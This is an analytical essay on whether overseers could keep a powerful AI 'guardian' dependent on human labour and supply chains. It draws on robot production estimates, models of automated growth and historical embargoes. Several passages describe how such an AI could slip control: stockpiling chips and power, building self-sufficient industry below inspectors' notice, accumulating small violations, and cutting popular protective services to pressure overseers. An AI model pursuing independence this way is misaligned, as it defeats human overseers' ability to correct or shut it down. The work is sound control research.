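One of Lee's reasons is the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots can dance more easily than they can pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that poor software limits today's robots more than poor hardware does. If so, better software could make existing robots much more useful. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives this some support by noting that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of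 touch. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the machines around them, so hands are probably not his best argument.

His argument about repair is better. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. If every robot broke down once a week and each repair took a day of another robot's work, repairs would take a seventh of the robots' working time. If each repair took a week, the robots would have no time left for anything else.

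Lee also learned caution from the delivery company Starship. Six years before the debate, he wrote that its sidewalk robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and the company grew, but they still aren't everywhere, possibly because they need human maintenance and deliveries earn little. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. This is good evidence about how fast robots spread when people design them and need to make a profit, but weaker evidence about the period Cotra is forecasting, when AI does the engineering. A guardian might also build robots that no company could afford to run.

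Another reason is tacit knowledge, what workers know but have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because they badly want more chips, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. If she is right, engineers lose some of their leverage each time they help train a system to do their job.

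Lee's last reason is that people may keep doing the final 1 percent of a job for a long time. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl through tight spaces to connect cables. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one awkward task, that person has to be there. Companies often find it cheaper to buy a specialised robot for 99 percent of the work and hire a human for the rest than to buy a robot that can do everything. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these leftover tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

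The last 1 percent may matter more to overseers than the other disagreements. If Lee is right, people will stay in AI's supply chain because they are cheap, even without a law to keep them there. But a guardian that wanted independence could pay more to replace them, so their low cost is a fragile basis for control.

Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might bypass robots by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can replicate themselves, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2001. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades to develop. This disagreement explains some of the difference between Cotra's and Lee's forecasts, and evidence about robot factories can't resolve it.

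### How many people AI needs now

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI running, and Lee agrees, but neither offers a count. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track how the number falls.

The available figures cover only part of the workforce. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports over 5,000 workers at one data-centre site in Abilene, Texas, with a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. At the same ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, although larger projects would probably need fewer workers per gigawatt. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* points out that data centres can't open without electricians, pipefitters and welders. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* cites forecasts that America could be short of up to 157,000 chip workers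 by 2030. None of these figures includes the miners, the power-station crews or the people who make parts for the machines that make chips.

The number of workers a guardian needs determines how many people have to refuse. If it needed 40 million, about one person in 200 worldwide would have to cooperate, compared with one in 8 million if it needed only 1,000. Cotra worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could find enough people by coercion or by recruiting volunteers.

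Those people might not need any skill. Cotra describes workers who wear head cameras and follow an AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions. So skilled workers could lose their leverage many years before AI becomes self-sufficient, even on Lee's slow timetable.

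### Building enough robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but doubling is easier from a few thousand robots than from a million. Most customers were buying them for research or marketing, because the robots could not yet do much useful work.

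Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became capable of most manual jobs. A company in a hurry could open a factory in six to nine months in China, but in most Western countries it would take two years or more. Converting an American car plant might take six to ten months.

They find that most components would not limit production. The most limiting is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Their reference robot needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of that type a year. If all of them went into humanoids, they would supply 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot. But reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips, and a surge in demand could plausibly increase production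 10 to 30 times by 2030.

Denain and Rivière think that if the surge came at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Cotra thinks a reasonably sized AI population would need millions of bodies, so this range could meet her requirement early in the 2030s if the software were ready. It would not meet Lee's requirement, because if factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted five years, the total would level off at 50 million, half of his lower figure of 100 million.

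The estimates are based on an expansion run by ordinary human managers and engineers, and they mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. They are therefore conservative about how fast production could grow later. Under these assumptions, people would make the first few million robots. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Any government that wanted to stop a guardian from acquiring robots would easily notice these factories.

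### How fast an automated economy could grow

Once robots can build robots, the number of human workers no longer limits production. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast production could then grow. He uses *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. For aluminium, for instance, they show how much electricity and ore the smelters bought. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables record the buildings and machines each industry uses.

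Today, more factories would be of little use without people to work in them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces things that have worn out. Binder assumes that robots and AI can do all the work, and asks how fast the economy could grow if all its output went into more machines, factories and robots.

A tiny economy that makes only machines shows how the calculation works. Suppose 100 machines make 90 new ones a year. Ten of these replace worn-out machines, and production uses up another 20 as parts. The remaining 60 add to the stock, which grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. If each new machine starts work at once, the stock doubles in $\ln 2 / 0.6$, or about 1.2, years.

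With hundreds of industries, the same accounts have to balance in every one of them:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here $x$ lists how much each industry produces. This output provides the materials that other industries use up ($Ax$), replacements for worn-out equipment ($Dx$), and the new equipment needed to grow at rate $g$ ($gBx$). The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

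Assuming 2017 American production methods, Binder estimates a doubling time of about 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, or nine months if they never stop. Both estimates include construction delays, harder mining and the cost of robots and computer chips. If half of the output went to consumers, doubling would take about 20 months. If companies redesigned production around cheap robot labour, his central estimate is four to eight months, but this rests on much less certain assumptions.

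The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Energy would be the slowest important industry to expand. It already makes up a large part of the economy, so it can't grow quickly by drawing resources from elsewhere, and power stations need a lot of equipment for the power they produce. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. A switch from fossil fuels to solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the whole economy's doubling time to nearly two years.

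Electricity may therefore be one of the last things a fast-growing guardian could fully supply for itself. But a guardian with modest needs could manage with a few power stations and wouldn't have to double a country's electricity supply.

Binder's calculation starts on the day AI can do all the work, so it can't show when that day will come. Lee could accept every growth rate in it and still expect self-sufficient AI to be fifty years away. The calculation does give reason to doubt that physical industry would keep growing slowly long after automation.

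Other critics doubt that every task can be automated. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, they could move to it from all the others, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer about growth, but it doesn't help a guardian that wants independence, because the people doing the remaining task can still stop production if that task is essential.

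He gives less weight to slow adoption, since a delay of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. He also doubts that regulation could prevent the growth permanently, because the factories and profits would move to a more permissive state or country. Overseers who refused to let a guardian build its own industry would face the same problem if another government offered it a site.

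### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the same growth into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better management of workers could double output, better-run companies could triple it again, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. They round the result to a tenfold increase in output. People would still do nearly all the physical work, so a general strike would be devastating. But a small strike would be more likely to fail than it is today, because the AI could quickly teach replacements the job.

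In the second stage, robots gradually take over the physical work until they can make more robots without human help. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and that growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. People's leverage would depend on how many essential tasks they still did.

The third stage is nanotechnology. Smaller things generally reproduce faster. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Such machines could probably use common materials, so overseers would have few supplies to withhold.

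Binder and Forethought both estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, but the agreement is not independent confirmation, because Binder suggested one of Forethought's two methods. That method compares the annual output of American factories with the value of their buildings and equipment. It initially gives a doubling time of about two years, which Davidson and Hadshar shorten because they expect AI to manage the factories better and run them day and night. Their other method, which estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its cost, is separate but cruder, and they trust it less.

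### From 1 percent to all of its needs

Once a guardian starts to supply itself, the time its overseers have left depends on how fast its industry grows. If that industry meets 1 percent of the guardian's needs, it has to grow 100-fold to meet all of them, which takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, doublings. That is about eight years if each doubling takes 1.2 years, or a little over three if each takes six months.

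| Years since the start | Share of needs met, doubling every 1.2 years | Share of needs met, doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 3% | 16% |
| 3 | 6% | 64% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 32% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

The guardian would look dependent for most of this time. Overseers who waited until it supplied a tenth of its own needs would have four years left at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one. Twenty months might be too short even to strengthen the chip locks that CNAS proposed.

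Growth might also speed up. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three took six months each, and the remaining growth continued at three months per doubling, the guardian would need about four years and eight months.

All these times assume that the guardian's needs stay the same. If its needs doubled every two years while its industry doubled every 1.2 years, the industry would take about 20 years to catch up. Overseers could therefore delay its independence by giving it more work, as long as they didn't also give it more factories.

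### Closure and the missing input

The table treats everything a guardian needs as one quantity, but extra steel can't make up for missing chips. An industry that makes 99 percent of its inputs still lacks closure, and if the missing input is essential, production stops when stocks run out.

If no input can replace another, then the scarcest one sets the limit. Let $x_i$ be the amount of input $i$ available and $a_i$ the amount that goes into each unit of output. The most that the industry can produce is

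$$Y = \min_i \frac{x_i}{a_i}$$

Suppose a robot has 1,000 kinds of parts and the guardian can make 999 of them. If it lacks only paint, it can still build unpainted robots, but if it lacks only gear reducers, it can't build the robot, even though it makes 99.9 percent of the parts. A guardian that made only 900 of the parts but could find substitutes for the other 100 would be more independent than one that lacked only the reducers.

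Binder's tables show how much each industry spends, and one entry can cover thousands of products. A cheap but essential lens would therefore hardly affect his growth rates, and the tables are not designed to find inputs of this kind.

The chip industry has several plausible chokepoints. GLOBAÏA, which has mapped 394 sites in the AI supply chain, lists the Dutch town of Veldhoven, where ASML builds its extreme ultraviolet machines, and the quartz mines of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A guardian that owned every data centre in the world could still depend on these two places.

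An input that looks essential may prove replaceable once someone has a strong reason to replace it. GLOBAÏA describes steel mills in Mariupol and Odesa as the former source of the world's neon, a gas used in the lasers that print chips. When war stopped the main Ukrainian producers in 2022, chip factories kept running on their stocks and on gas from elsewhere. Similarly, a guardian without extreme ultraviolet machines might use older equipment to print less advanced chips that were still good enough for its job, though it would need more of them and more electricity.

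Replacing an essential input can still take years. Early in the Second World War, Japan captured the plantations that had supplied most of America's natural rubber. The United States already knew how to make synthetic rubber and spent heavily on it, but building the industry from almost nothing took four years, according to Denain and Rivière. A superintelligence would probably learn faster than wartime chemists, but it would still have to build the factories.

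The number of missing inputs matters too. Suppose a guardian has a 90 percent chance of replacing any one essential input before its stocks run out. If it lacks ten and the attempts to replace them are independent, its chance of staying in operation is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a guardian clever enough to replace the hardest input could probably replace the other nine. Ten inputs that are hard to replace for different reasons, such as a rare mineral, a slow-growing crystal and a skill that only a few technicians have, would be a better safeguard than ten that it could make in the same factory.

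## How long does a cut-off take to work, and can it be used twice?

A guardian that can't make an essential input may still have time to replace it if its stocks last long enough. *Run-down time* is how long a force or guardian can operate on what it already has after supply stops. Nobody has cut off a guardian, but governments have often cut off armies from foreign weapons and spare parts. Those armies usually lasted longer than the governments hoped, and several used the time to build an arms industry.

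### Iran's F-14s

In the 1970s the Shah of Iran bought F-14 Tomcats, which were among the US Navy's most advanced fighters. Iran received 79, with American training and ten years of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). A revolution overthrew the Shah in 1979, and students took hostages at the American embassy. President Jimmy Carter then imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

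The spares should have lasted through most of the 1980s, but Iraq invaded in September 1980, and the F-14s flew long patrols that used up parts very quickly. Iran kept only 20 to 30 of the planes operational during the eight-year war and stripped many of the others for components. It lost just 12 to 16 F-14s in the war, according to The National Interest's *What Do Iran and Top Gun Have in Common?*, so shortages probably grounded more of the fleet than Iraq destroyed. A guardian's stocks could also run out early if its overseers cut it off during an emergency.

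After that, the fleet shrank very slowly. The National Interest later counted about 20 fully capable aircraft. Trench Art, a military news site, put the usual number at about a dozen in 2025, and the analyst Tom Cooper thinks about ten could fly when the 2026 war began. These are outsiders' estimates, but they suggest Iran kept some F-14s in service for more than 45 years without American support.

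Iran managed this by copying some parts and buying others through brokers and front companies. American investigators arrested eight people in 1985 over parts allegedly stolen from an aircraft carrier. According to Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*, dealers also bought surplus parts from the US government and resold them to Iran, and the United States sold Iran F-14 parts during the Iran-Contra affair. When the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them torn apart so that nobody could sell the parts to Iran.

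The embargo still did a lot of damage. By the 2010s, according to the military news site Task & Purpose, the fleet had largely moved from front-line duty to training and limited service. Ward Carroll, who flew in F-14s for the US Navy, says an F-14 would have no chance against a modern fighter. But Iran's effort to make its own parts also helped its missile and drone programmes, and Washington can't disable those weapons by refusing to sell fighter parts.

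### Turkey and South Africa

The American embargo on Turkey was much shorter. Turkey used American weapons when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and Congress cut off arms sales and military aid in February 1975. Turkey kept its troops on the island, and they are still in northern Cyprus today. In July 1975 it suspended American operations at bases and listening posts on its territory, some of which monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress eased the ban that October and allowed Carter to end it in 1978.

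Turkey founded the military electronics company Aselsan in 1975, at first to make radios. Its arms industry stayed small for decades, and the air force kept buying American planes. By 2024, Turkish companies were exporting more than $7 billion of military equipment a year. When Canada stopped supplying cameras for Turkey's Bayraktar drones in October 2020, the manufacturer was testing an Aselsan camera about a month later. The 1975 embargo thus helped create a company that made a different embargo less effective 45 years later. Turkey had other reasons to build up its arms industry, which still depends on some foreign parts. Its new fighter, the Kaan, first flew in 2024 with American engines.

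South Africa had more warning. The UN Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo in 1963 and made it compulsory only in November 1977. By then the apartheid government had a state arms company, Armscor, and local factories were making foreign-designed aircraft and armoured cars under licence. Armscor then developed a long-range gun, the G5, with help from the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull, who went to prison in the United States for illegal exports. In December 1984 the Security Council, worried by South Africa's arms exports, asked other countries not to buy South African weapons.

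The embargo hurt the air force more. South Africa could rebuild its old French Mirages with foreign help, but it couldn't buy a modern fighter. In Angola in 1987 and 1988, its pilots faced newer Soviet MiG-23s. This was probably one reason the government agreed in December 1988 to leave neighbouring Namibia, along with the cost of the war and pressure from both superpowers. If so, the embargo took more than ten years to have that effect, and it did so by denying South Africa the kind of weapon it found hardest to make.

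### China's limits on rare earths

China's recent export controls on rare earths caused damage within weeks. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles, data centres and robots. China refined 91 percent of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and made 94 percent of the leading type of permanent magnet, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

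In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven heavy rare earths and for magnets that contain them. In May it exported 1,239 tonnes of magnets, 74 percent less than a year earlier, according to *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* (Keen and Georges, 2026). Some carmakers cut production or briefly closed factories. China later granted licences, and its magnet exports recovered to 5,952 tonnes in December.

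A column in Mint, *China's policy of rare-earth export restrictions has already whittled down its monopoly*, says China's rare-earth export controls forced President Donald Trump to retreat on tariffs. China announced much wider controls in October 2025 but suspended them for a year under a trade truce. In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* in The Straits Times.

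The columnist also argues that each new restriction makes other countries better at finding rare earths elsewhere. So far it has, but slowly. The Australian company Lynas now separates heavy rare earths in Malaysia, which its then chief executive said nobody outside China had done for 20 years (Mint's *The Pentagon needed rare earths—and found a supplier in Malaysia*). In the quarter to June 2026 it made 19 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths used in magnets, more than double the previous quarter's output (Australian Mining's *Lynas revenue hits four-year high on record rare earth prices*). Shanghai Metals Market, a price service, expects a Lynas expansion and projects in France and Namibia to reach commercial scale in 2027 or 2028.

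China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025. Controls that began in April 2025 can't explain all of that decline. The share would still be 70 percent in 2035 if planned projects open on time, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security* (2026). Magnet factories are further behind, and those planned outside China could use only about a third of the rare earths that mines outside China are expected to produce by 2035.

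Meanwhile, heavy rare earths became scarcer outside China. At the end of September 2026, dysprosium oxide cost about 16 times as much in Europe as in China, according to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). Part of that price gap came from American buyers stocking up before January 2027, when the Pentagon will stop buying magnets that contain Chinese material. Even so, buyers had been looking for other suppliers for almost 18 months and still couldn't get enough.

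### Using the same threat again

China had also restricted rare-earth exports in 2010. The IEA notes that Japan responded with policies that cut its demand by 30 percent from the 2010 level. But Japan was still vulnerable when China tightened controls on sales to it in January 2026. Chinese customs data cited by Investing News Network show no exports of dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan that year.

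China had regained much of its leverage by selling cheaply. The analyst John Kaiser says it responded to the boom of 2009 to 2012 by increasing supply until prices were too low for outside producers to compete. This may be harder to repeat, because the Pentagon has guaranteed Lynas and the American company MP Materials a minimum price for two light rare earths.

China has also threatened to withhold the equipment needed to replace its products. Its suspended October controls covered equipment for separating rare earths and making magnets. According to the IEA, only one company outside China sells the equipment for one important step in making better magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Armies under embargo could usually try other sellers, but anyone trying to produce rare earths or magnets outside China may need Chinese equipment.

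A supplier can therefore use the same threat twice if it takes a long time to replace and can win its customers back. A guardian's overseers could slow replacement by withholding chipmaking tools as well as chips, but low prices would do less to win the guardian back. Carmakers return to a cheap supplier because they need to make a profit, whereas a guardian that wanted independence could keep an expensive factory running in case of another cut-off. A cut-off that failed to disable the guardian would also show it which input to replace next.

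### Hours for power, years for chips

If a guardian's data centres used grid electricity and had no generators, they would stop within minutes of a cut-off, when their batteries ran out. Diesel generators commonly add a day or two, or longer if someone delivers more fuel. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI unable to replace people would remain vulnerable because it needs a constant supply of electricity and people don't.

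Overseers lose this leverage if the guardian has its own electricity supply. A nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 months to two years between refuellings, and solar panels can last for decades, although the guardian would need batteries at night. Some AI companies already build gas plants beside their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Overseers could still close the gas pipeline, but they would lose that option if they let the guardian switch to solar.

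A guardian's existing chips would keep it running for much longer. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI, lasts about five to seven years. Others in online debates claim that GPUs last for decades, and argue that an AI unable to get more would keep its chips clean and well cooled. The estimates differ partly because companies often replace working chips with newer ones that do more with the same electricity, while a guardian cut off from new chips would keep any that still ran.

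Failure data can narrow this down a little. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Problems with the GPUs or their memory caused about half of these interruptions. If every such problem had permanently destroyed a GPU, about 9 percent of the GPUs would have died per year. The true rate was probably lower, because some GPUs work again after a restart or repair.

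If 9 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, 57 percent would be left after six years and about 15 percent after twenty. Old chips might fail faster, and 54 days of data can't rule that out. The calculation still suggests that a guardian would lose its chips gradually, much as Iran lost its F-14s. If it could do its essential work with a quarter of its original chips, it could last almost 15 years at that rate.

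### How much industry a guardian needs in advance

Suppose that all the chips last exactly six years and the guardian's own industry doubles its capacity every 1.2 years, which is Binder's estimate for an automated economy. It has time for five doublings, so its capacity grows 32-fold. A guardian that already makes about 3 percent of what it needs can therefore replace its suppliers before the chips fail. In general, if $T$ is the run-down time and $d$ is the doubling time, the share it has to make at the start is

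$$s = 2^{-T/d}$$

| Run-down time | Share needed if capacity doubles every 1.2 years | Share needed if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| 2 years | 31% | 6% |
| 5 years | 6% | 0.1% |
| 6 years | 3% | 0.02% |
| 7 years | 2% | 0.006% |

If the guardian has only two days of power in reserve when the cut-off begins, it must already generate nearly all the electricity it needs. If it has six years of chips in reserve and can double its production every six months, it needs to start by making only about 0.02 percent of its supplies. If factories that could meet all its needs would cost $100 billion, it could start with about $24 million worth, which inspectors might easily miss.

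The calculation assumes that even a small version of the guardian's industry has closure, meaning that it can make every input it needs. Without closure, one missing input could stop growth almost immediately, even if the guardian made most of its inputs at the start. Advanced chip factories may also be too expensive to start on a small scale, so the guardian would probably have to begin with simpler, slower machines.

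The formula also assumes that the guardian's needs stay the same and that nobody bombs its factories. But it leaves out any chips the guardian makes before the six years are up, and anything the guardian saves by doing less work.

Overseers could improve their position by limiting the guardian's stocks. Stockpiles can be very cheap compared with the harm they prevent. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of the magnet rare earths they import, including finished magnets, for a net cost of about $200 million. A guardian with its own budget would have good reason to buy such reserves. If overseers allowed it only a few months of spare parts, some supplies could run out before its factories had doubled once.

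### What a cut-off costs the overseers

A cut-off also ends the protection that the guardian provides. The United States had a milder version of this problem when it needed help from countries it had embargoed. Turkey responded to the American embargo by suspending operations at posts that the United States used to watch the Soviet Union. The United States also sold weapons to Iran despite its own embargo, partly because it wanted Iran's help in freeing American hostages in Lebanon.

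Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month of a catastrophe that only the guardian can prevent, and that the guardian stops protecting people when the overseers stop supplying it. A one-month cut-off then carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. Overseers willing to accept a risk of up to 5 percent could continue the cut-off for five months. If they had to wait six years for the chips to wear out, the risk would be slightly more than 50 percent.

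With these numbers, a guardian with two days of fuel has reason to take a threat to cut its electricity seriously. A guardian with six years of chips would expect its overseers to give in long before it did. It might keep working for the first few years so that people would become less willing to lose its protection as the chips ran down.

The overseers might still carry out their threat if they feared the guardian more than the catastrophes. They probably would if it openly rebelled and they still could. They would be much less likely to risk a pandemic just because it had bought 50 more robots than they allowed. A guardian could therefore become independent through a series of small violations, each too minor to justify a total cut-off.

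### Withholding a little at a time

Overseers could respond to small violations with small cuts, such as delaying a tenth of the guardian's new robots or switching off one data centre for a week. China's export controls already work somewhat like this. In late November 2026, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium and several other materials to the United States by only two months. Licensing rules and a ban on sales to American military users remained in force, as Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. Renewing the suspension for short periods lets China keep threatening to restore the ban without giving up most of its sales.

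Partial withholding can also be hard to interpret. American officials complained that month that China hadn't fully kept its promises on rare earths (The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026)). Gulf News' *Why rare earths are becoming the 'new oil'* reports that some Chinese companies had declined American orders because they feared how Beijing might react. This ambiguity may suit China but would be dangerous with a guardian. If the guardian couldn't tell which conduct had caused a cut, it might conclude that obedience wouldn't restore its supplies.

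The guardian would also choose how to use whatever it had left. American officials sometimes respond to budget cuts by closing a popular service first, a tactic known as the Washington Monument syndrome. A guardian that lost 10 percent of its electricity could stop watching for pandemics and keep its mines running. To prevent this, overseers would need to control each site separately, perhaps through separate power lines or chip licences, so that they could close a mine without affecting the pandemic work.

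A small cut also warns the guardian and leaves it strong enough to respond. Rare-earth buyers began paying for new mines and refineries even though China had restored most of their magnet supplies within months. A guardian might develop new sources much faster. Partial withholding is therefore safest when the guardian can't replace the input soon and its overseers would notice if it tried.

Overseers could also make a total cut-off easier to bear by keeping other defences that don't rely on the guardian, such as disease laboratories and police. They could then switch it off briefly on quiet days to show that people can manage without it. If these defences cut the monthly risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, overseers who would accept a total risk of 5 percent could hold out for a little over four years. That would make a threat to cut off the guardian's power much more believable, but it is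 still a shorter time than the six years the guardian's chips might last.
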